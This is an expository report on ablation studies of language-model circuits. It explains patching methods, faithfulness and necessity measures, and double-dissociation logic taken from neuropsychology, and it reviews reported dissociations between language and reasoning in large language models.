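# Dissociation and redundancy tests in ablation studies of language-model circuits

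## Circuits, ablation and the possible outcomes of an ablation experiment

In an ablation study, researchers disable part of a system and infer what that part does from the resulting damage. They use this method on language models, which are neural networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and score every token in their vocabulary as a possible continuation. To ablate part of a model, an experimenter overwrites the numbers that part outputs, runs the model again on the same text and compares the new scores with the old. Many claims in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts, rest on such comparisons. The conclusions they support depend on the replacement value, the measure of damage, and how the ablation affected the model's other abilities.

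### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use for ablation experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each token, it assigns weights to the tokens up to that point, reads mostly from those with high weight, and writes something derived from them at the current position. An MLP block processes each position separately, passing what it reads through many simple units called neurons and writing out the result. In this report, "component" means an attention head or a whole MLP block, while smaller units such as neurons are called by their own names.

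Heads and MLP blocks all write to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each position. The stream begins as an encoding of the token and its place in the text, and every component adds its output to it. If x is the stream at the start of a layer, the stream at the end is

x + (sum of the outputs of the layer's heads) + (output of the layer's MLP block).

After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can replace one term and leave the others in the same layer as they were. But the old stream also passes along unchanged, so information always has a route around the removed component. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) base their analysis of ablation effects on this fact in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

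A circuit is a subset of a model's units and their connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The units may be coarse, such as whole MLP blocks, or fine, such as single neurons. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 components and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Two tasks can therefore share an MLP block as a component without sharing any neurons in it. Some researchers instead build circuits from features, which are patterns of activity that an auxiliary network, usually a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the model. The auxiliary network re-expresses the model's activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary.

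### Indirect object identification

The standard example of a circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes unfinished sentences of one type: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task bears the name indirect object identification, or IOI. A simple procedure solves it: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups:

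- Previous token heads (2) copy information about each token to the position after it.
- Duplicate token heads (3) attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has occurred before.
- Induction heads (4) produce the same signal by another route, attending from the second "John" to the token that followed the first. They rely on the previous token heads to find it.
- S-inhibition heads (4), where S stands for subject, bring this signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John".
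- Name mover heads (3) attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Negative name mover heads (2) also attend to names but lower the score of the name they attend to.
- Backup name mover heads (8) take over the copying once the name movers are gone.

The list contains no MLP blocks because Wang and colleagues left them intact in their main experiments. In a side test, the model still did the task well when they removed any single MLP block except the first. When they removed all the later blocks at once, it could no longer do the task at all.

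GPT-2 small is good at IOI, but its accuracy depends on the scoring. On 100,000 sentences that Wang and colleagues generated from 15 templates, it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, reports 92% when the right name must outscore every other token in the vocabulary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on its own run of the task.

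### Overwriting a unit

Ablation replaces a unit's activation, the value it outputs on a given input, with one that doesn't carry the normal signal. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a set of inputs, which preserves whatever is constant across the set and removes whatever varies. Resample ablation uses the unit's activation on another input, either one drawn at random or a copy of the original with only the detail under study changed. Optimal ablation, proposed by Li and Janson (2024) in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, uses the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's.

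Wang and colleagues gave up zero ablation because its results were noisy. They suspected that later units rely on the average output of earlier ones as a baseline, which zeroing removes. For IOI they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, none of them repeated. This average keeps the information that a name belongs in that position, but not which name it is or that it is repeated. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) repeat a further objection from earlier work, that zeros and averages both lie far from any activation the model actually produces. Resample ablation addresses this objection, but every method distorts the model in some way beyond the intended removal.

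The matched input also partly determines what the experiment measures. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the experimenter makes it by swapping one name for a random name, the experiment measures how the model ranks the right name above a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name.

An experimenter with a matched pair of inputs, an original (clean) sentence and an altered (corrupted) one, can do activation patching in two directions. Noising means running the model on the clean sentence and replacing a unit's value with its value from the corrupted sentence, to measure how much performance falls. Denoising means running the model on the corrupted sentence and restoring a unit to its clean value, to measure how much performance recovers. Noising is resample ablation with a matched input.

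Noising and denoising can lead to opposite conclusions about the same unit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why with logic gates. Suppose that a unit C gives the right output only if units A and B both work (C = A AND B). Noising either A or B spoils the output, so noising finds both. Restoring only one of them in a corrupted run has no effect, because the other is still corrupted. Now suppose that C needs only one working input (C = A OR B). Restoring either A or B brings the output back, so denoising finds both, but noising only one has no effect because the other still carries the signal. *reward-lens* (2026), which accompanies a software library of the same name for studying models that score other models' answers, follows the common shorthand of listing noising as a measure of necessity and denoising as a measure of sufficiency. By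 that shorthand, neither A nor B in the OR gate is necessary, even though C needs at least one of them to work.

### Measuring the damage

The usual measure for IOI is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. If "Mary" has a logit of 15.5 and "John" has 12.0, the difference is 3.5. Models turn logits into probabilities by exponentiation, so "Mary" is e^3.5, or about 33, times as probable as "John". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov and colleagues, 2023) gives the same ratio for the average IOI sentence. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in the intact model.

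Different measures can give different results for the same ablation. Suppose an ablation cuts the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 3.5 to 1.0. The ratio of their probabilities falls from 33 to 2.7, but "Mary" is still more likely than "John", so a count of correct choices between the two would show no damage. The logit difference ignores all other words, even though the right name had an average probability of only 49% in Wang and colleagues' data. Zhang and Nanda (2023) argue in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that probability can miss components that work against the right answer, because a probability already near zero has hardly any room to fall.

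**Necessity** means that removing the circuit damages the behaviour more than a stated control does. A control is needed because removing any large set of units does some damage. As their control, Li and Subramani remove a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. They divide the difference in accuracy between the two ablated models by the intact model's accuracy. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly when intact, 80% without the random set and 35% without the circuit, necessity is (80 − 35) / 90 = 0.5. Removing the circuit lowers accuracy by 55 points, but 10 of those would be lost by removing any set of that size and make-up.

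**Sufficiency** means that the circuit alone, with the rest of the model ablated, reproduces the behaviour, and **faithfulness** is the score for how closely it does so. In Wang and colleagues' test the 26 heads alone reached a logit difference of about 3.10 against the full model's 3.56. The gap of 0.46 is 13% of the original, so they credit the circuit with 87% of the model's performance. Mueller and colleagues prefer a ratio that also takes account of the score with every component ablated:

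faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model).

If the fully ablated model still scored 1.0, the same circuit would get (3.10 − 1.0) / (3.56 − 1.0) = 0.82. They also separate two aims that "faithfulness" had covered. If the aim is to find the units that help performance, a circuit scoring 4.5 is excellent. If the aim is to match the model, including whatever lowers its performance, 4.5 is too high.

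A faithful circuit may still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues found that a reduced circuit with no backup or negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than their full 26-head circuit. They therefore added a **completeness** criterion, which requires the circuit and the model to keep matching when the experimenter removes the same units from both. For example, if a model has two identical circuits, either of which yields a logit difference of 3, a researcher who has found only the first will measure perfect faithfulness, because the circuit and the model both score 3. If the researcher then removes that circuit from both, nothing remains of the circuit, so its predicted score is 0, but the model still scores 3. Removing random subsets or whole groups of the 26 heads revealed only small mismatches. But a search that picked heads one at a time to make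 the mismatch as large as possible found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test.

**Minimality** means that the circuit contains no idle units. In the model with two identical circuits, removing one unit from the first changes nothing, because the second still yields 3. If the second circuit is removed beforehand, removing that same unit lowers the score from 3 to 0. The unit does contribute, but the experimenter has to choose which other parts to remove first in order to show it. Using this test, Wang and colleagues found that every head in their circuit contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used a stricter test, which the IOI circuit did not pass. They compared the effect of removing each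 connection with the effect of removing a random connection added to the circuit for the purpose. About 20% of the IOI circuit's connections could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

### Five outcomes

These measures cover only one task, so an experimenter has to test other tasks to learn whether a circuit is specific to that one. An effect is selective if the ablation impairs performance on the target task but not on comparison tasks that it could have impaired, and broad if it impairs performance on unrelated tasks to a similar degree.

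Li and Subramani found selective damage, nonselective damage and no damage in one study of five models and six tasks. They measured the specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed minus its mean loss when the other tasks' circuits are removed. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, the gap averaged 29.4 percentage points for circuits made of neurons. For circuits made of whole components it averaged 0.7, so a task lost about as much accuracy whichever circuit they removed. Removing the neuron-level circuit for IOI, however, left IOI accuracy unchanged.

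Shi and colleagues tested a published circuit that a small transformer uses to complete variable names in the documentation of Python code. Removing the circuit did clearly more harm than removing random connections from outside it, but only as much harm as removing random connections drawn from the entire model.

Ablation can also improve performance. In GPT-2 small, corrupting the direct output of either negative name mover raises the IOI logit difference. A larger experiment by Vaidvanathan and colleagues shows that the same heads can help or hinder depending on which others are ablated. Resample ablation of the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablation of the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. If these effects were additive, ablating all 144 would have lowered it by 6.19, but it fell by 3.68. The difference of about 2.5 is an interaction, the part of a joint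 effect that the sum of the separate effects doesn't account for. The 118 heads help the intact model, but once the circuit is ablated they push towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raises the logit difference by about 1.1.

Each outcome admits at least two readings.

| Outcome | One reading | A rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target task suffers | The units form a mechanism separate from those of the comparison tasks | The comparison tasks withstand any damage better |
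| All tasks suffer | The tasks share the ablated units | The replacement values disrupted later layers |
| No task suffers | The units play no part in the behaviour | Other units do the same work, or the measure is too coarse |
| A random set does equal damage | The circuit has no special role in the task | The random set included units of the circuit, or others that matter as much |
| Performance improves | The units work against the behaviour | The units do harm only in the state that the experiment created |

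Researchers hold three views of what ablation reveals, depending on which column of this table they favour. Some think selective damage reveals separate mechanisms for separate tasks. Others think most circuits consist of components that many tasks share, so they expect broad damage. The third view is that when an ablation has no effect, redundancy may be the reason.

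## Why selective damage is taken as evidence of a separate mechanism

The argument from selective damage to separate mechanisms comes from neuropsychology, which studies the mind and brain through people with brain injuries. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces its modern form to a 1955 paper by Hans-Lukas Teuber. Damage to both temporal lobes makes it harder to tell visual patterns apart, and Teuber wanted to know whether those lobes have a specifically visual function. He thought that finding another ability intact, such as telling objects apart by touch, would be too weak as evidence, because visual discrimination might simply be the more fragile of two abilities that both depend on the temporal lobes.

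Earlier work on rats gave Teuber reason to worry that selective damage might not indicate a separate mechanism. In 1930 Karl Lashley reported that destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any part, seriously disturbed its habit of running a complex maze. The habit of running a simpler maze survived lesions of up to 50%. A 30% lesion would therefore damage one habit and spare the other, although on Lashley's account the same tissue served both. Teuber suggested that a large lesion may do two kinds of harm at once, one depending on its location and the other on its size.

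His remedy was to look for a lesion elsewhere with the opposite effect. Temporal damage that impairs vision but spares touch is a single dissociation. If damage somewhere else impairs touch but spares vision, the two results form a double dissociation, and they can't both be explained by one ability being easier to damage than the other.

### The premises

Teuber was asking where in the brain a function sits. From the 1960s, cognitive neuropsychologists used the same pattern to ask which separate components the mind has, wherever they sit. For example, after surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits in order. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits after a severe head injury, yet he learned new material for the long term normally. The leading theory held that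 everything reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. HM fits that theory, since he may have lost only what long-term memory needs in addition. KF's normal long-term learning despite such poor short-term memory conflicts with it, and when Elizabeth Warrington first described the case to Tim Shallice, he told her that it was theoretically impossible.

To get from such patients to separate components, an observer needs at least three premises, which Davies sets out:

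- The system consists of components that work somewhat independently of each other.
- Damage to one component leaves the others working as before, so far as they can without it. The neuropsychologist Max Coltheart calls this subtractivity, because it allows damage to remove parts of the system but not to add any.
- Everyone has the same components before the injury. Without this premise, HM and KF might differ because their memories had always worked differently.

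Ablation of a language model satisfies the last of these automatically, because the experimenter ablates the same model each time. Subtractivity is less certain, because the later layers keep their weights but receive an altered residual stream, and they may respond to it in ways they never do in the intact model.

Shallice's *Précis of From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1991), a summary of his 1988 book, lists three ways in which a patient's deficits can mislead: tasks may differ in the resources they need, people may differ before their injuries, and the brain may reorganise afterwards. A model with fixed weights has no individual differences and cannot relearn, but its tasks can still differ in the resources they need.

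### What one shared resource can and cannot produce

Suppose a model scores 90% on both task A and task B, and an experimenter ablates two sets of units, X and Y, in separate runs.

| | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% | 90% |
| X ablated | 40% | 88% |
| Y ablated | 87% | 45% |

The result for X alone could arise because X belongs to a mechanism for A, or because A and B share a resource. A resource here means a single quantity that both tasks draw on and that ablation reduces, such as the number of working units in a common pool. Suppose the intact model has 100 units and ablating X leaves 60. If A needs about 90 units to run well and B needs only 60, then A drops to 40% and B stays at 88%.

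Damage can impair one task and spare another only because the impaired task is harder. Shallice calls this a resource artefact. For example, a patient may be able to read common words but not rare ones. This is not evidence of a separate subsystem for rare words, because rare words are harder to read. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, compare this to walking and running. Many people who walk normally can hardly run, although both activities use the same parts of the body.

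The shared-resource account also predicts that if an ablation lowers B from 88% to 45%, A will score no higher than 40%, because such an ablation must leave fewer than 60 units. But when the experimenter ablates Y, B falls to 45% and A stays at 87%.

Different numbers would not rescue the account. Let r(X) and r(Y) be the amounts of the resource that remain after each ablation, and assume only that neither task ever gets worse when more of the resource is available. Then:

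- A scores lower without X (40%) than without Y (87%), so r(X) must be smaller than r(Y).
- B scores higher without X (88%) than without Y (45%), so r(X) must be larger than r(Y).

They cannot both be true, whatever the shape of the curves that relate accuracy to the resource, so no single resource of this kind can produce the results in the table.

The proof compares each task's score under one ablation with the same task's score under the other. Shallice showed that comparing the two tasks with each other after each ablation can mislead. Suppose that A's score falls little under mild damage and then collapses as damage increases, while B's declines steadily. A mild ablation might leave A at 88% and B at 65%, and a severe one might leave A at 20% and B at 40%. A scores higher after the mild ablation and B scores higher after the severe one, which looks like a double dissociation. But both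 tasks score lower after the severe ablation than after the mild one, as they would if both relied on a single resource and the severe ablation removed more of it.

### Plaut's lesioned network

Ruling out a single shared resource does not establish that each task has its own mechanism. The best-known demonstration uses an artificial neural network that Plaut and Shallice built to study reading disorders in *Deep Dyslexia* (1993). *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined one of the network's double dissociations in detail.

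Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives two patients' scores for reading concrete words, such as "tart", and abstract words, such as "tact". PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones, while CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. The standard inference would be that the brain has separate components for the two kinds of word.

The network learned to turn the spelling of 40 words, half of them concrete, into their meaning and then into their sound. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with hidden and clean-up layers of ten units each. Two pathways matter for the double dissociation, and both process every word. The direct pathway runs from the letters through a hidden layer to the features of meaning, and produces a rough version of the word's meaning. The clean-up pathway runs from those features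 to a layer of clean-up units and back, and brings this rough version closer to the exact meaning.

Removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the hidden layer severely impaired the reading of abstract words but left concrete words relatively intact. Removing 70% of the connections from the features of meaning to the clean-up units harmed concrete words more than abstract ones. Plaut and Shallice found the same pattern in the errors on pairs of similar-looking words, one abstract and one concrete. After damage to the direct pathway, 15.6% of errors replaced the abstract word with its concrete partner, and 3.9% did the reverse. After damage to the clean-up pathway, the figures were 0% and 23.8%.

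Plaut and Shallice explain this by the number of features of meaning each kind of word has. Concrete words have more, so they activate the clean-up units strongly and get a lot of help from them. Abstract words have fewer, so they leave most clean-up units near the middle of their range and rely more on the direct pathway. Damage to the direct pathway therefore hurts abstract words more. Slight or moderate damage to the clean-up pathway affects both kinds about equally, and only severe damage hurts concrete words more. The states of the clean-up units in the undamaged network support this explanation. However, if abstract words depend less on clean-up, their activity should already be better organised by meaning before clean-up begins, but activity for concrete words was better organised throughout.

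Plaut's result shows that a double dissociation does not imply a separate component for each task. The two pathways do different jobs, but neither job is reading only abstract or only concrete words. The result is consistent with the proof about a single resource, because the network has two resources, which its tasks use in different proportions. In the worked example, A and B could both use X and Y, with A more sensitive to the loss of X and B to the loss of Y.

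Bullinaria accepts the result and thinks the only disagreement is whether to call the two damaged sites "modules", a word he would rather avoid. His own concern is the size of the networks. In 1995, he and Nick Chater found that networks without specialised parts show only single dissociations once they are large enough. In small networks, one unit can contribute so much to an output that it behaves like a module by itself. When he gave a network 30 hidden units, many single contributions to an output unit were much larger than the unit's total input, so removing one could change the result in either direction. With 100 hidden units, very few were. He concludes that a simulation may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before its dissociations are trustworthy.

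In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) later found opposite deficits after damage to a single set of connections. They removed the hidden layer and connected the letters directly to 113 features of meaning, which also connected to each other. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies had a larger deficit for concrete words. Many of these copies had lost accuracy on both kinds of word and differed only in which kind was more impaired, which is a weaker result than a double dissociation in which each lesion spares one task.

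Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that the apparent double dissociations in their single-route network are the tails of a bell curve. Most random lesions do similar harm to both tasks, and a few happen to harm one task more than the other. An experimenter who tries hundreds of ablations and reports only the most lopsided result in each direction can therefore produce a double dissociation from chance variation.

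### How much a double dissociation implies

John Dunn and Kim Kirsner worked out a framework in 1988 for deciding what can be inferred from double dissociations, and returned to the question in a 2003 editorial for the journal *Cortex*, *What can we infer from double dissociations?* According to a commentary by Kadlec and van Rooij, the framework's main result is that reversed association, a stronger pattern than double dissociation, is enough to infer that at least two processes underlie the tasks. Bullinaria credits Dunn and Kirsner with showing that double dissociation does not in general justify inferring modules.

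An ordinary double dissociation does not prove that two tasks use separate mechanisms, because the proof about a single resource rests on the assumption that more of the resource never makes a task worse. Suppose one internal setting affects both tasks. A suffers when the setting is too low, B suffers when it is too high, and the intact model has a value in between. Ablating X lowers the setting, so only A fails, and ablating Y raises it, so only B fails, although both ablations change the same quantity. Davies cites a simulation in which Christopher Kello and colleagues produced a double dissociation by varying only the input gain of a network's hidden units, which controls how sharply they respond to their input.

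The table in the worked example only barely rules out such a setting. If X lowered it, B should have stayed at 90% or improved, and if Y raised it, A should have done the same. Instead, B fell by 2 points and A by 3, but chance could account for both drops. A reversed association requires clearer evidence that the two tasks fall together in some comparisons and move in opposite directions in others. Ablating a further set Z would provide that evidence if it left A at 60% and B at 55%. To explain both losses, the setting would have to be too low for A and too high for B at once, which is impossible if each task responds to the setting in one direction only.

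Even then, the conclusion is only that more than one process is involved. Plaut's network has more than one process, but none is specific to either kind of word.

Defenders reply that neuropsychologists never needed the inference to be conclusive. Teuber did write that a double dissociation is necessary for "conclusive proof". But Lawrence Weiskrantz noted in 1968 that it is logically insufficient, and he later called the argument pragmatic but "no less valuable for that". Davies argues that a double dissociation works like other scientific evidence, by inference to the best explanation. It counts in favor of theories that explain it well and against theories that don't.

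His main example is a double dissociation in reading that two theories can explain. Some patients read regular words and made-up words well but stumble over exceptions such as "pint", which they may rhyme with "mint". One patient, KT, read all the regular and made-up words correctly but only 47% of irregular words. Others show the opposite pattern, such as WB, who read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. One theory attributes the two patterns to damage to separate routes, one that looks up known words and one that converts letters to sounds by rule. A rival theory has one route through meaning and one directly from spelling to sound, and the direct route can learn to read exceptions as well as made-up words. On this theory, losing the route through meaning may not harm the reading of exceptions at all, depending on how the two routes divided the work during learning.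 Both theories have working computer models, so the double dissociation alone is not enough to choose between them.

Chater, one of the critics, takes a similar position in his own *Cortex* paper. He denies that double dissociation is a reliable general method for uncovering cognitive structure, but thinks that particular deficits can count against particular models. A single dissociation is sometimes enough. WB's pattern of deficits alone challenges some network models of reading, as KF's challenged the theory that long-term memory depends on short-term memory. In both cases, the patient contradicted a specific prediction of the theory. An ablation result is more informative when the experimenter can use it to test a rival explanation with a similarly specific prediction.

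### Transistors that stop one game

A selective effect can also mislead researchers about what the removed part does, even when it is real and repeatable. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed its transistors one at a time and found that some removals stopped one game but left the other two running.

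The chip has no part dedicated to Donkey Kong. The game is a program in memory, and the transistors carry out small operations, such as steps in adding two numbers, that any program may use. Removing a transistor may stop only Donkey Kong because the other two games don't need the operation it supports. If we inferred function from selective damage, we would call it a Donkey Kong transistor. Testing a fourth game that also needed the operation would make the same removal look less selective, although the transistor's function would not have changed.

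How selective an effect is depends on which tasks the experimenter tests, whereas a part's function is what it does with its inputs. To identify the function, an experimenter needs evidence beyond selective damage. Wang and colleagues, for instance, described the heads of the IOI circuit by what they attend to and write, as well as by the effects of removing them.

Chater and Ganis argue that the problem also arises in systems that have separate parts. They systematically damaged a simple electrical system and concluded that double dissociations in a modular system typically will not reveal its modules.

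### When selective damage supports separateness

Before a selective effect can support separate mechanisms, the experimenter has to rule out a single shared resource. This takes at least two ablations with opposite effects. The model must score lower on A without X than without Y, and lower on B without Y than without X. Both differences must also be larger than chance would produce. With 100 questions per task, the standard error of a score near 88% is about 3 points, so chance could explain the gap between 90% and 88% but not the gap between 88% and 45%. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, in *Wanted* (2003), developed statistical tests for the equivalent problem with single patients. They warn against treating the average and spread of a small control group as exactly known, which is also a risk when comparing a circuit with only a handful of random ablations.

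If the experimenter found X and Y by searching through many candidates, the effects should reappear on questions not used in the search. The experimenter should also report the spread of results across all candidates to show how unusual X and Y are. Both ablations should use the same replacement method. In Bullinaria's simulations, the type of damage affected how fast accuracy fell on one kind of item relative to another, so setting X to zero but replacing Y with its average could create a difference unrelated to what X and Y do.

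Partial damage cannot rule out that both tasks use both parts in different proportions, as in Plaut's network. Removing X in steps until none is left tests this, because B's accuracy should eventually fall if B needs even a little of X. In Plaut's network, removing all the connections from the letters to the hidden layer would have prevented it from reading concrete words as well as abstract ones, because letters had no other route to meaning. If B still scores 88% with all of X removed, the model can do B without X, although another part may have compensated. The comparison task must also be one that damage could have impaired. In the worked example, ablating Y shows that B's accuracy can fall.

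A result that passes these tests supports the claim that A relies on something that B does not need. A and B may still share most of their machinery. Davies points out that two overlapping systems can doubly dissociate if each has some part of its own. The parts that differ may even do the same kind of work. Shallice gives the example of two people with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. Each can see where the other cannot, which is a double dissociation, but the cells that serve the two places perform the same analysis on different parts of the image.

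## Dissociations reported in language models

Several groups have reported dissociations in language models, some using methods taken directly from neuroscience. The strength of each result depends on whether a second ablation produced the converse deficit, as a double dissociation requires, whether the ablations removed the same number of units, and whether damage could have impaired the spared task.

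### A language network in 18 models

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) made the most direct case that language models contain units specialised for language. They used a localiser, a short experiment neuroscientists use to find the brain regions that serve one ability. To find the human language network, neuroscientists scan people as they read sentences and strings of made-up words, and look for regions that respond more to the sentences.

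AlKhamissi and colleagues ran 18 models on 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words. They treated each number in the residual stream after each layer as a unit, so LLaMA-3-8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position, has 131,072 units. For each unit they computed a t-value, which is the difference between its average activation on sentences and on non-words, divided by a measure of how much its activation varies from text to text. They call the 1% of units with the highest t-values, about 1,300 in LLaMA-3-8B, the model's language network.

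They ablated these units in ten of the models. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B then produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When they ablated the same number of random units instead, it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog". On three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding, ablating the 0.125% of units with the highest t-values lowered scores by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random sets of the same size.

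Localisers for other abilities worked less well. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units involved in demanding reasoning by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for units involved in social inference by comparing ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten stories about outdated photographs or maps. They tested ten instruction-tuned models. In three, ablating the reasoning units harmed performance on difficult maths problems more than ablating random units did. In four, ablating the social units had the same effect on performance on false-belief questions.

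These results do not amount to even half of a double dissociation. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared ablations of language units with ablations of the same number of random units, but only on language tasks. They did not find another task that survives the loss of the language units. They acknowledge that the human separation of language from other abilities "is not evident in LLMs", because a model that cannot understand its input cannot do any task posed in words. They found that the language units respond more to sentences than to equations or computer code, but a unit can respond weakly during a task and still be necessary for it. They also did not test language after ablating the reasoning or social units, so they did not show the converse deficit either. In an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where he works, AlKhamissi suggested testing the first half with a model that accepts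 images, which could try to identify objects or do mathematics after losing its language units.

In a follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested one part of the converse pattern for reasoning and social inference in 11 language models and five models that also accept images. If the two localisers find separate mechanisms, removing the social units should harm social tasks more than removing the maths units does. Instead, removing the maths units did more harm on all three social benchmarks, and removing the social units did not harm social tasks significantly more than removing random units. On a maths benchmark, removing the units with the lowest activation did significantly more harm than removing either the most active units or random ones. Each ablation removed 1% of units, so a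 difference in the number removed does not explain these results.

### Formal and functional skill

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues give the fullest statement of the idea that language and reasoning might separate inside a language model. They distinguish formal competence, which is getting the form of language right, including word formation, grammar and word meanings, from functional competence, which is using language to achieve things in the world. Functional competence draws on formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation and social inference. They argue that in humans, the language network handles formal competence and other brain networks contribute to functional competence. They suggest that language models might become better at functional tasks if they had a similar division, whether developers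 build it in or it emerges during training.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested whether training had produced separate mechanisms for formal and functional linguistic tasks. They studied five models with two to eight billion parameters on five tasks of each kind.

| Formal tasks | Functional tasks |
|---|---|
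| Subject-verb agreement: "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | Indirect object identification (IOI) |
| Gendered pronouns: "The heroine went home because" → "she" | Entity tracking: name the object in Box F after reading what each box contains |
| Negative polarity: "The customer that the managers liked has" → "never", not "ever" | Coloured objects: give the colour of one item from a list |
| Word categories: "Roses are a type of" → "flower" | Greater-than: complete the end year of a war that began in 1842 |
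| Plurals of invented words: one "trult", two → "trults" | Capitals: "France, whose capital," → "Paris" |

For each task, Hanna and colleagues looked for the most important connections between components. Ablating every connection in turn would take too long, so they estimated the effects. They multiplied the change in the sending component's output between an original and an altered input, such as "keys" and "key", by the rate at which the performance measure changes with the receiving component's input. That rate varies with the input, so they calculated it at several points between the original and the altered one. They then ranked the connections by the size of their estimated effect and kept the smallest top group that reached a faithfulness of at least 85%.

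If a model had a language network like the human one, circuits for formal tasks would overlap heavily with each other and very little with circuits for functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. They also measured cross-task faithfulness by running the circuit for one task on another task with the rest of the model ablated.

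| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The overlaps did not fit the prediction, because two formal circuits overlapped only slightly more than a formal and a functional circuit did. Nearly all the overlaps were larger than random circuits would produce. The largest were between closely related tasks. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43, and the overlaps among IOI, entity tracking and coloured objects averaged 0.27.

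Formal and functional circuits might overlap because the functional tasks also require reading English. To check this, Hanna and colleagues added simple sums such as "25 + 3 =" and a task of repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal circuits. Connections between MLP blocks, running through the whole depth of the model, make up much of what all the circuits share. Excluding these connections at least halved the size of the circuits, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

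Cross-task faithfulness gave more support to the hypothesis. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster with no functional task in it. The separation was clearer when they built the circuits from whole components or from neurons. They conclude that formal circuits resemble each other in what they can do, although the models have no single formal network made of the same units.

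This tests sufficiency in both directions, so it does not establish a converse deficit. A formal circuit that cannot do a functional task lacks something the task needs, but the task may also need everything in the formal circuit. It probably needs at least part of it, since every circuit included every MLP block. The circuits also differed in size, from 0.71% of the model's connections for subject-verb agreement to 3.00% for coloured objects, and some of the largest were best at tasks other than their own. Even within a group, a typical circuit recovered only 11% to 14% of the performance on another task. The difference from the 1% or 5% recovered between groups is real, but the low recovery within groups limits how strong the separation can be.

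### The outlier objection

Hanna and colleagues also explain the language-network result differently. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and just rounding those activations can ruin a model's performance. They argue that a search for large differences in activation tends to select these outliers. AlKhamissi and colleagues then set them to zero, which is far from their normal values. The collapse could therefore come from ablating outliers, even if they have nothing to do with language.

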